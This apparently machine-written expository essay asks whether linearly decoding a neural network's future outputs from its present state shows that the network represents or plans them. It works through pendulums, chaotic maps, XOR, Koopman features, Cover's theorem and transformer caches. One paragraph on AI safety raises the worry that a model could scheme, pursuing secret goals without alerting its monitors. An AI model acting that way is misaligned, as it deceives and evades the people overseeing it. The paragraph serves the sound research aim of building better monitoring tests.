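# Deterministic dynamics and the linear decodability of future outputs

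## The argument and the terms it uses

A swinging pendulum's position and velocity determine where it will be in three seconds. If the pendulum is two metres long, loses nothing to friction and swings through a small angle, its displacement in metres three seconds from now is about 0.94 times its present displacement plus 0.16 times its present velocity in metres per second. Although this calculation takes only two multiplications and an addition, nobody says that the pendulum represents its future.

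The same issue arises, less obviously, in neural networks. Researchers who study language models and game-playing programs record the numbers inside a network at one moment and often find a formula that uses them to predict what the network will do several steps later. This could mean that the network represents the coming action, or even plans it, but the numbers may instead be only an initial condition, like the pendulum's, from which the later behaviour follows. Neuroscientists face the same choice between explanations when they record from the motor cortex before a movement.

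### The argument in steps

The argument uses a few terms from the theory of dynamical systems. The *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it does next; for the pendulum, this is its position and velocity. An *output* is what the system does or produces; for the pendulum, this is the position an observer sees. The *horizon* is the number of steps between the state the observer reads and the output the observer predicts from it. Dynamics are *deterministic* if the present state fixes the next state exactly. A system is *closed* if its later states depend only on its present state, with no new input or randomness.

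1. In a closed system with deterministic dynamics, the present state fixes every later state, and with it every later output.
2. The output at any given horizon is therefore a function of the present state: the same state always leads to the same output.
3. A decoder is a rule that takes a state and returns a prediction, so a perfect decoder for the later output exists, whatever goes on inside the system.
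4. Finding a decoder for a later output therefore does not by itself show that the system represents that output.

The first three steps are true almost by definition. The fourth is about evidence. A decoder exists whether or not a system represents its future, so an observer cannot tell from the decoder's existence alone whether the system does.

The argument seems to have no founding text, but its notion of a state is old. *Prototypical Recurrent Unit* (2016), a paper on network design, takes from system theory the idea that a state completely summarizes past inputs, so someone who knows the state learns nothing more about later outputs from the history before it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, touches on the argument in a remark about language models. In a deterministic model, the complete input constrains every later activation (the numbers the network computes as it runs), so probing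 those activations cannot reveal information that the input lacked.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a language model that always outputs the same token (a word or a piece of a word) and another that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of either model. It can ignore the constant model's state, and for the counting model it needs only the latest number, to which it adds two for each step ahead. Neither task requires planning, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that decoding a future token is insufficient evidence of planning.

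### States and probes in neural networks

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines the hidden state as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_t)$, where $f$ is a fixed function, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and $y_t$ is the item the network has just read. A recurrent agent is a recurrent network that also acts, for instance in a game, and receives a new view of the game after each action. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) sets out the general scheme, which adds a function that turns the state into the system's output.

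An experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates several of these terms. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The experimenters tried to predict the agent's actions up to ten steps later from the whole memory that one of its layers carries forward. Their predictions beat the baseline, but not by a large margin. An action that the agent later takes may still be hard to predict from its memory.

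Most current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text in a stack of layers and do not compress the past into a single hidden state. At each token the model holds a vector, and each layer adds its results to it. This running total is called the *residual stream*. Sion recorded activations from Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and obtained 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers for every prompt. The vectors at one token are only part of the model's state, because the model also uses the vectors at earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

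Whether chance affects the output depends on how the program picks each token. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Under *greedy decoding*, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, which Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write as an argmax in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again. Nothing enters from outside, so a model decoded greedily is a closed system until a user types something new. Under *sampling*, the program draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks lower-scoring ones. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) generated their texts for *Parascopes* at a temperature of 0.3, which gives chance a modest role. Hanna and Ameisen mostly decode greedily and use a temperature of 1.0 as a baseline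 for how much two continuations differ by chance alone. Under sampling, the state determines the probabilities of later tokens but not which tokens are drawn.

A *linear probe* multiplies each component of a recorded vector by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher fits the weights to examples and leaves the network unchanged. If the target is a choice among four moves, the probe computes one weighted sum for each move and picks the move with the largest sum. The pendulum formula is a linear probe with two weights. Many published probes are more flexible. For example, Dong and colleagues used small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can combine components in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

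A probe that weights thousands of components can fit its examples closely without learning anything that applies to new ones. Researchers therefore report *held-out accuracy*, the score on cases they kept out of the fitting. Dong and colleagues used 60% of their data for fitting, 20% for choosing among versions of the probe and 20% for the reported scores. Held-out accuracy can be much lower than accuracy on the fitting data. Some of Sion's probes, which had to identify a point on a path through a small symbolic maze, scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the mazes used for fitting and between 0.24 and 0.31 on new families of mazes.

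Held-out accuracy does not expose every empty success, however. A probe on the constant model would score perfectly on new cases too.

### Decodable in principle, linearly decodable, represented

Discussions of future outputs often run together three claims of quite different strength.

An output is *decodable in principle* if some function of the state gives it, however complicated. Determinism guarantees that such a function exists for a closed system. But the function may amount to running the whole system forward, in which case the decoder computes the output instead of reading it from the state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about a well-known experiment on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the full board from the model's activations, but the probes may have computed the board themselves. In the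 same experiment, the researchers edited the board inside the model, and it went on to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. This is better evidence that the model itself computes the board.

The decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts an agent's entire plan at once, because a decoder that received its own earlier predictions as input might produce a plausible sequence of moves from very little information.

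Calling an output *linearly decodable* is a stronger claim. It means that a linear probe predicts the output well on held-out cases, which determinism does not guarantee. A cryptographic random-number generator is deterministic, and its internal state fixes every number it will produce unless it is reseeded, but no weighted sum of the digits of that state predicts those numbers to any useful degree. A successful linear probe therefore reveals something about how a network arranges its information, and the network's determinism alone does not explain why the probe works.

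Linear decodability is not enough for representation, since the pendulum's future outputs are linearly decodable and the pendulum does not represent them. A system *represents* an output only if one of its states stands for that output and the system uses the state that way. Philosophers disagree about what this takes, but a probe's score alone does not show whether the system uses the state. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested language models on rhyming couplets and found the coming rhyme linearly decodable at the line break in all three model families they studied. When they swapped activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) similarly allows that the hidden activations of a recurrent agent that does no planning may simply be a more compact description of the present situation.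 Such a description can help predict the next few actions without containing any of them.

A failed probe also does not prove that a representation is absent. A network might represent a future action in a form that a particular probe cannot detect, and Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own decoders. Sion draws a slightly different distinction, between information about possible futures, the operations that construct that information, and its causal influence on the choice. Evidence for one of these does not establish another.

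### What is at stake

Some researchers count decodable future content as planning. Dong and colleagues conclude that a language model exhibits "response planning" if a probe of the prompt's activations predicts properties of the coming answer, such as its length, at better than a trivial level. Pochinkov and colleagues use a similar test as an explicit working definition, under which a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale is decodable before the model writes it. They set aside whether models plan in a human sense, and they acknowledge that a complex enough probe might infer plans that are not there. In work on game-playing agents, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) treats linear decoders that recover an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead as a sign of planning capacity. One can also recover the agents' positions up to 50 to 100 steps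 back from the same states, much as one can calculate a frictionless pendulum's past as readily as its future from its current state.

Others ask for causal evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation that causes the later token and also shapes the words leading up to it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, likewise look for an encoding of the future token that influences what the model writes. The disagreement is partly about what "planning" means. Researchers can define it as decodability, but this causes confusion when readers take the word in its ordinary sense and conclude that the model is working towards a goal.

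This matters for AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned that a model that can plan without stating its plan in words could scheme, that is, pursue secret goals, without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. A test for hidden plans would be of little help to those monitors if a program that counts in twos can pass it.

Three further kinds of evidence would strengthen the case that a decoded future action is a representation. A *horizon-invariant encoding* is one that the same probe can read no matter how far off the action is. *Abstraction* means that the encoding stays the same across situations and routes that lead to the same action or outcome. *Reuse* means that computations other than the one that finally produces the action also use the encoding. *What's the Plan?* reports this for rhyming verse, where changing the activations at the end of one line alters the words leading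 up to the next rhyme.

The pendulum has no horizon-invariant encoding of its position, because a forecast for one second ahead needs weights of about −0.60 and 0.36 instead of 0.94 and 0.16. The model that always outputs the same token does have a horizon-invariant encoding, since one probe works for every horizon. Horizon-invariance is therefore weak evidence without abstraction or reuse.

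## What determinism guarantees and when a linear readout exists

A weighted sum of state variables predicts a pendulum's motion but not the output of a cryptographic random-number generator. Both systems are deterministic, so determinism cannot explain the difference.

### The unrestricted decoder

Let $x(t)$ be the state at step $t$, $F$ the rule that produces the next state, and $G$ the function that turns a state into an output:

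$$x(t+1) = F(x(t)), \qquad y(t) = G(x(t)).$$

Two steps ahead, the state is $F(F(x(t)))$. If $F^k$ stands for $F$ applied $k$ times, the output at horizon $k$ is

$$y(t+k) = G(F^k(x(t))).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the present state, so a decoder that computes $D_k(x) = G(F^k(x))$ makes no error, whatever $F$ and $G$ are. The proof applies equally to a pendulum, a pocket calculator and a trained network.

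The decoder needs the complete state. A pendulum's position without its velocity does not determine where it will be a second later, because it could be swinging in either direction.

The derivation does not restrict the form of $D_k$. A linear probe must have the form $w \cdot x + b$, and most functions do not have that form.

### Linear dynamics give an exact probe

There is one case in which the form comes out right at every horizon. Suppose that each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $A$ and that the output is a weighted sum with a row of weights $C$. Then

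$$y(t+k) = C A^k x(t).$$

Since $CA^k$ is itself a row of weights, it is an exact linear probe for horizon $k$.

Take a point in the plane that each step rotates by 30 degrees about the origin, and let the output be its first coordinate. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 30^\circ & -\sin 30^\circ \\ \sin 30^\circ & \cos 30^\circ \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = (1, 0), \qquad CA^k = (\cos 30k^\circ, -\sin 30k^\circ).$$

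The probe's weights rotate as the horizon grows. They are (1, 0) for the present output, (0.87, −0.5) one step ahead, and (0, −1) three steps ahead, where the forecast depends only on the coordinate that is not the output. At six steps they are (−1, 0), and at twelve they return to (1, 0). The small-angle pendulum's state also rotates, by about 127 degrees each second, if its velocity is divided by its angular frequency of 2.2 radians per second. The weight of −0.60 in its one-second forecast is the cosine of that angle.

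A system that chooses among discrete actions can also have an exact linear probe. If $C$ has one row per action and the system takes the action with the largest score, then $CA^k x$ gives the scores $k$ steps ahead.

An invertible linear change of coordinates cannot create or destroy a linear readout, but a nonlinear one can. If a researcher records $z = Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, the weights $wM^{-1}$ applied to $z$ give the same output as $w$ applied to $x$.

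### The doubling map in two notations

The doubling map is a standard example of chaos in one dimension. Its state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and each step doubles $x$ and discards the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Let the output be the first binary digit of $x$, which is 0 if $x$ is below one half and 1 otherwise. Doubling $x$ moves its binary digits one place to the left, and discarding the whole part removes the digit that crosses the binary point. The output $k$ steps ahead is therefore digit $k+1$ of the present $x$.

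Since the state is a single number, a linear probe for a two-valued output comes down to a threshold: it predicts one value below some cut and the other value above it. Suppose that $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval. At horizon 0, a cut at one half is perfect. At horizon 1, the correct answer runs 0, 1, 0, 1 over the four quarters of the interval, and a cut at one quarter is right on three of them, which is the best any cut can do. At horizon 2 the answer alternates over eight intervals, and the best cut is right on five. In general there are $2^{k+1}$ alternating intervals. The best cut is right on one more than half of them, for an accuracy of

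$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{k+1}}.$$

| Horizon | Output is | Best threshold on $x$ | Best probe on the digits of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | digit 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | digit 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | digit 3 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 3 | digit 4 | 56.25% | 100% |
| 10 | digit 11 | 50.05% | 100% |

The last column comes from writing the same $x$ as a vector of its binary digits, $(b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots)$. Each step shifts every entry one place to the left, and the output is $b_1$. The output $k$ steps ahead is therefore $b_{k+1}$, which is already a component of the present vector, so a probe with weight 1 on that component and 0 on the others is exact. Because the shift is linear, this probe is another instance of $CA^k$.

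The number and the vector carry the same information and go through the same sequence of states. At horizon 10, a linear probe predicts the output perfectly from the vector but practically no better than chance from the number. Linear decodability therefore depends on the coordinates used to represent the system's state. Determinism does not fix these coordinates, which in a neural network are set by the architecture and training.

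### XOR, and a register that hides its next bit

Splitting a state into digits does not always help. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a system's next output is the XOR of two bits in its present state, and let $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ be the score that a linear probe computes. For any choice of weights,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

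A correct probe would need both scores on the right to be above its threshold and both scores on the left to be at or below it, which is impossible. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear classifier gets three of them correct. A least-squares fit does worse, because it predicts one half for every combination.

A three-bit register shows how this can arise within one system. At each step the bits $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$ become $(b_2, b_3, b_1 \text{ XOR } b_2)$, and the output is the first bit. At horizons 0, 1 and 2 the output is one of the present bits, so a linear probe is perfect. At horizon 3 the output is the XOR of $b_1$ and $b_2$. If all eight states are equally likely, no linear probe exceeds 75% accuracy at any horizon from 3 to 6. At horizon 7 the register is back in its starting state, and the probe is perfect again. Linear accuracy can therefore drop sharply in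 one step and recover later, even though the output is decodable in principle at every horizon.

Engineers call this device a linear-feedback shift register. "Linear" here means linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where XOR is addition, whereas a linear probe adds ordinary numbers.

Networks of threshold units, the simplest model neurons, can fail in a similar way. Each unit switches on if a weighted sum of the present state is large enough, so a linear probe with the same weights can predict it one step ahead. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) uses this to distinguish such a network from a random function. Given enough pairs of a state and its successor, the test checks whether a linear threshold can sort the states by the first bit of their successors. If it can, the pairs almost certainly came from a network. The guarantee covers only one step, because in two steps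 a network can compute XOR. It first computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", then switches a unit on if the first is true and the second is false.

### Smooth dynamics over short horizons

Linear probes often work even so, and the most general reason is that a smooth function looks linear from close up. Choose a reference state $x^*$ and let $x^*_j$ be the state $j$ steps after it. The *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix that describes how each component of the next state responds to a small change in each component of the present one. For states near $x^*$,

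$$D_k(x) \approx D_k(x^*) + \nabla G(x^*_k)\, J(x^*_{k-1}) \cdots J(x^*_1)\, J(x^*_0)\,(x - x^*),$$

where $\nabla G$ is the row of rates at which the output changes with each component. The product of matrices has the role of $CA^k$, except that the matrix may differ at every step of the path.

The approximation deteriorates as the system carries neighbouring states apart. The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ measures how fast this happens: a small difference between two states grows on average like $e^{\lambda k}$. Suppose a probe has to serve a group of states that lie within a distance $\delta$ of one another, and that the dynamics or the output function bend noticeably over a distance $L$. The group reaches that size after about

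$$k \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{L}{\delta}$$

steps, and beyond that no single set of weights is likely to fit. In the doubling map every step doubles a difference, so $\lambda = \ln 2$. A group of states one thousandth of the interval wide covers the whole interval after about ten steps, and a group one millionth wide lasts for only about ten more. A researcher who fits one probe to everything a system does is working with a large $\delta$, so in a chaotic system the usable horizon is short.

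Chaos also causes the unrestricted decoder to fail at long horizons when the measurements are imperfect. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits of $x$ can predict the outputs up to horizon 19 but has no information about the output at horizon 20. The guarantee in the derivation holds only if the observer knows the state exactly.

A system can lose its linear readout without being chaotic. A pendulum released from 60 degrees takes about 7% longer per swing than the small-angle formula predicts. After roughly 21 seconds, the two-metre pendulum is at the opposite end of its swing from the formula's prediction. A new set of weights could correct the timing for that amplitude, but no single set works for both large and small swings.

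If the exponent is negative, neighbouring states converge, and at long horizons every starting state leads to much the same output. A probe can then score well by predicting a constant. A probe also does better when the output changes slowly. A foraging agent can move only a limited distance in one step, which probably contributes to the success of the position decoders in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*.

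### Adding nonlinear features

The digit vector made the doubling map linear by replacing one number with many functions of that number. In the early 1930s the mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced a general form of this move. As Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, present it, one stops following the state and follows functions of the state, called *observables*. The *Koopman operator* $\mathcal{K}$ turns an observable $g$ into the observable that gives the value of $g$ one step later:

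$$\mathcal{K}g = g \circ F, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (\mathcal{K}g)(x(t)) = g(x(t+1)).$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ is nonlinear, because evaluating a weighted sum of two observables one step later gives the same weighted sum of their later values. The output function $G$ is an observable, and the perfect decoder $D_k$ is $\mathcal{K}^k G$.

Every future output is linearly decodable if the probe may read infinitely many observables, because those include $D_k$ itself, and the probe only has to give it a weight of 1. The nonlinear computation then happens in producing that feature. Linearity is informative only if a short list of features suffices.

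For some systems a short list does suffice. Brunton and colleagues discuss a system with two numbers in its state:

$$x_1 \mapsto \lambda x_1, \qquad x_2 \mapsto \mu x_2 + (\lambda^2 - \mu)\, x_1^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are now constants of the system. The squared term makes the rule nonlinear. Add $x_1^2$ to the state as a third component. Its own next value is $\lambda^2 x_1^2$, so all three components now evolve linearly:

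$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \mu & \lambda^2 - \mu \\ 0 & 0 & \lambda^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}_{t}.$$

If the output is $x_2$, the exact probe at horizon $k$ has weights $0$, $\mu^k$ and $\lambda^{2k} - \mu^k$ on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$. When $\lambda = 0.9$, $\mu = 0.5$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are drawn independently and uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, the best linear probe on $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone explains 91% of the variance in the output one step ahead, 59% two steps ahead, 26% three steps ahead and 4% five steps ahead. Adding $x_1^2$ lets the probe explain all of the variance at every horizon.

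Brunton and colleagues also give a smaller set of coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2 - x_1^2$. Each step multiplies the first by $\lambda$ and the second by $\mu$, so the dynamics are linear. But the output $x_2$ is not a weighted sum of these two coordinates, so a linear probe on them would recover it only partly. An exact linear readout requires features that evolve linearly among themselves and an output that is a weighted sum of those features.

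Few systems have a finite list that meets both conditions, although how few has been disputed. Brunton and colleagues argued that no finite list containing the state can exist for a system with several isolated fixed points (states that the dynamics leave unchanged), because a finite linear system can have at most one isolated fixed point. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) refuted this often-repeated claim in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They took a linear system in three dimensions with a whole line of fixed points and built a curved surface that the flow never leaves and that crosses the line at exactly two places. On the surface, the flow acts as a nonlinear system in the plane with two isolated fixed points, while the three coordinates of the surrounding space evolve linearly. Their version in which the list also contains the state uses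 20 dimensions.

Arathoon and Kvalheim caution that many obstructions remain. A system with two or more stable resting states that each attract nearby states has no exact smooth linear version of finite size. A simple model of a decision, in which activity settles into one of two patterns, therefore has no such version.

A linear probe may predict a discrete outcome perfectly even when the dynamics are nonlinear. For example, the one-dimensional rule $x \mapsto \tanh(2x)$ drives every positive number towards about 0.96 and every negative number towards about −0.96. The current sign of $x$ determines the final outcome, so a threshold at zero predicts it without error any number of steps ahead. An exact linear version of the dynamics is sufficient for a linear readout but not necessary, because a discrete output needs only a flat boundary between the states that lead to different outcomes.

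When a finite list of features does not evolve linearly, the usual remedy is to approximate the operator by projection onto the list, as *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes. Fitting a linear probe by least squares does the same for one output, finding the weighted sum of recorded components that is closest to $D_k$ on average over the states in the data.

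A lookup table is the opposite extreme from the short list. Any deterministic system with finitely many states becomes linear if each state has its own component, equal to 1 when the system is in that state and 0 otherwise. The three-bit register needs eight components, and a linear probe on them can be perfect at every horizon, including those where XOR previously made it fail. The number of components grows quickly, however. A vector of 5,376 sixteen-bit numbers, the length that Sion recorded from Gemma, would need $2^{86{,}016}$. The probe also could not generalize to states absent from its training data, because it would learn about each state only from examples of that state.

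Training can produce useful features too. In *Inference via Interpolation* (2024), a network learns to represent states by a contrastive method, which teaches it to tell states that belong to the same sequence from states that do not. Under the paper's assumptions, if $\psi_0$ is the vector for the present state, the vectors for future states follow a bell-shaped distribution around

$$\frac{c}{c+1} A \psi_0,$$

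where $A$ is a matrix and $c$ is a constant that limits the length of the vectors. The expected future vector is therefore a linear function of the present one. Individual futures scatter around it, so the result concerns averages.

### Random networks with a trained readout

A network can supply enough features for a linear probe without having learned anything. In *reservoir computing*, researchers build a recurrent network with random connections, feed it a sequence of observations, and train only a linear readout. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Echo State Networks trained by Tikhonov least squares are L2(μ) approximators*, study a common version, the echo state network, whose state follows the rule

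$$x_{k+1} = \sigma(A x_k + C z_k + b).$$

Here $z_k$ is the current observation, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $A$, $C$ and $b$ are chosen at random and then kept fixed. The readout is a linear probe $W^\top x_k$, fitted by least squares with a small penalty on large weights.

Hart and colleagues prove that such a readout can approximate any target that depends on the observed system's state and has a finite average square. The observed system must be *ergodic*, which means roughly that one long run visits all its typical states in their proper proportions. The network's state must eventually stop depending on where it started. Different states of the observed system must also put the network in different states, which Hart and colleagues call a non-trivial assumption. With enough units, enough data and a small enough penalty, the average squared error then falls below any chosen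 level.

A future observation is one such target because the present state of the observed system determines it, so the theorem covers any fixed prediction horizon. A probe can read future observations from a network whose internal connections were not trained to predict or plan. The network and the observed system together form a closed system, though the network alone does not, because it receives observations from outside.

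The theorem does not specify how many units or how much data are needed. In a chaotic system, the target becomes more irregular as the prediction horizon grows, like the alternating intervals of the doubling map, so the number of units needed will probably grow too. The theorem also bounds only the average error, so the readout may be far off on rare states. If the network takes the readout's one-step predictions as its next inputs, small errors accumulate until the predicted path departs from the true one.

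Hart and colleagues tried the method on the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations whose path circles around two lobes. They fed one of the three variables to a random network of 300 units and trained the readout to recover another variable at the same moment, so the experiment tested the recovery of hidden information, not forecasting. The fit improved as they raised the number of training points from 300 to 4,000. The error fell in sudden drops, when the path crossed to the other lobe and added new states to the training data. Even with 100,000 points, they found no regular rate of improvement.

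### Repetitive outputs

Some outputs are easy to predict because the system keeps doing the same thing. Hanna and Ameisen's constant and counting models do only this, and the coordinates of their states hardly affect prediction.

Partial repetition is more common and easier to overlook. Suppose an agent makes 20 identical moves along a corridor, turns, and makes 20 identical moves in another direction. A probe that reads only the current move and predicts the same move again is right 95% of the time at horizon 1 and 75% of the time at horizon 5, even though it has no information about when the agent will turn. These scores are valid on held-out data, because the repetition continues there.

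### Few examples in many dimensions

A probe can also appear to succeed because it has too many weights for the number of examples. Thomas Cover published the standard result on this, the function-counting theorem, in 1965. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) had already set out the count and its main consequences.

Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and label each one 0 or 1. There are $2^N$ ways to do this. Cover counted how many of them a linear probe without a constant term can reproduce perfectly. The points must be in *general position*, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number is then

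$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that a probe could reproduce before the new point arrived remains reproducible with at least one label for that point. It remains so with both labels if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight shift of that boundary then puts the point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N, d-1)$ labellings of this kind, and

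$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1).$$

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the formula.

A constant term counts as one more dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains. For the four combinations of two bits, a probe with a constant term therefore has $d = 3$ and $N = 4$, and the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are XOR and its negation.

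Suppose a researcher records vectors of 4,096 numbers and labels each one at random. With up to 4,096 examples, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling. With 8,000 it can fit about 98% of labellings, with 8,192 exactly half, and with 8,400 only about 1%. The transition becomes sharper as the dimension grows, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit as a step where the number of examples is twice the dimension. With fewer examples than that, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the vectors carry any information about the labels.

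Real activations may be harder to fit than these figures suggest. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that data confined to a lower-dimensional structure, such as two flat subspaces joined together, need not be in general position, and then fewer labellings are separable. Adding features makes more labellings separable. Cover showed that the same counting formula applies when the added features are products of coordinates. These products let a linear probe compute XOR, which equals $a + b - 2ab$. Adding all squares and pairwise products to a vector of 4,096 numbers gives about 8.4 million features, and the step beyond which most labellings are not separable moves to nearly 17 million examples.

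These results concern fit to the training data, not held-out accuracy. A probe that perfectly fits 8,000 random labels will still be right only about half the time on new examples. Cover also studied when the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data would label it differently. For random labels that a probe can fit, the proportion of ambiguous new points is $C(N,d)/C(N,d+1)$. In high dimensions, this proportion stays near 1 until the number of examples $N$ reaches twice the dimension $d$, then falls to about $1/(N/d - 1)$. With 4,096 dimensions, half of all new points are ambiguous at about 12,300 examples and a tenth at about 45,000. Cover's calculation does not account for the clustering of real categories, which can make a new point much easier to classify.

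### The corrected claim

In a closed deterministic system, some decoder can recover any later output from the exact, complete state. A linear probe can do so on held-out cases only to the extent that $G \circ F^k$ is close to a weighted sum of the recorded components over the states the system visits. For a discrete output, the probe succeeds only to the extent that such sums can define the boundaries of $G \circ F^k$ over those states. The doubling map and the three-bit register are therefore counterexamples to the strong form of the argument, that determinism makes future outputs linearly decodable.

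Smooth motion, repetitive behaviour or a large set of random features can meet this condition, even if nothing in the system represents the future.

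## Whether trained networks meet the argument's premises

The guarantee requires a closed, deterministic system and a decoder that receives its complete state. Neural networks in practice often fail to meet one of these conditions. A program may draw tokens at random, a user or a game may send new input, and a probe usually reads only a small part of the state.

### The complete state of a language model

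Under greedy decoding, the text so far is a complete state. A transformer's *key-value cache* is a second one. At every layer, the transformer computes two vectors for each token, a *key* and a *value*, which later tokens use to look up information about it. The program stores these vectors in the cache to avoid computing them again.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that this cache is an exact state. A token cannot affect the keys and values of the tokens before it. If $X_n$ is the cache after $n$ tokens and $w$ is the newest token, the next cache and the scores $z$ for the following token depend on nothing else:

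$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w).$$

The cache and the newest token thus determine the greedy continuation, just as the text does. This makes a transformer a kind of recurrent network, as *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) argued. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer's hidden state, unlike that of a standard recurrent network, grows with every token. They also found that a model could discard much of this state and still do nearly as well on long texts, in some cases keeping only an eighth of the cache.

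A probe on one vector reads far less than the model's full cache. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, such a vector has 768 numbers. The cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, or nearly 19 million for a full context of 1,024 tokens.

Pakniyat also points out that a model with a limited context has finitely many states, so its greedy output must eventually repeat. This doesn't explain loops that begin after a few dozen tokens, though Pakniyat offers it as the reason greedy output often gets stuck in loops. GPT-2 small has about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts, so it could write for longer than any computer will ever run before repeating itself and still be consistent with the theorem.

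### Greedy decoding on real hardware

On a real computer, the text alone does not always determine the output. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Servers process many prompts together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce next-token scores that differ in their last digits, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may output a different one.

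Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, one at a time and in batches of 32. In one 16-bit number format, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a separate comparison of formats, it changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, and at none with 32-bit numbers.

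Such changes are rare at any one step, but one change can affect every later token. In their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its two highest scores reduced this to 38.1%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that hardware and batch size can also change test results. Across 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% in bfloat16 and almost none with 32-bit numbers.

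None of this is random. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated a run with the sequence alone in the batch, no token changed. The premise holds again if the state includes the batch and the hardware. But if a researcher records activations in one batch and generates the text in another, those activations may not determine the continuation that the probe is meant to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which the greedy output for one prompt changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of eight copies, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

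### One vector can identify the whole prompt

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the function from a prompt to the final-layer vector at its last token is injective with probability one. That vector therefore determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the greedy continuation, so the whole continuation can in principle be decoded from that vector without the rest of the cache.

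The proof compares two prompts and follows the squared distance between their vectors as the network's weights vary.

1. Every component of the network is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. The squared distance is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve in the plane has no area.
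3. For any two prompts, some choice of weights keeps the vectors apart. For example, an attention head can look almost entirely at the first token where the prompts differ. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere.
4. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in a set with no volume. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
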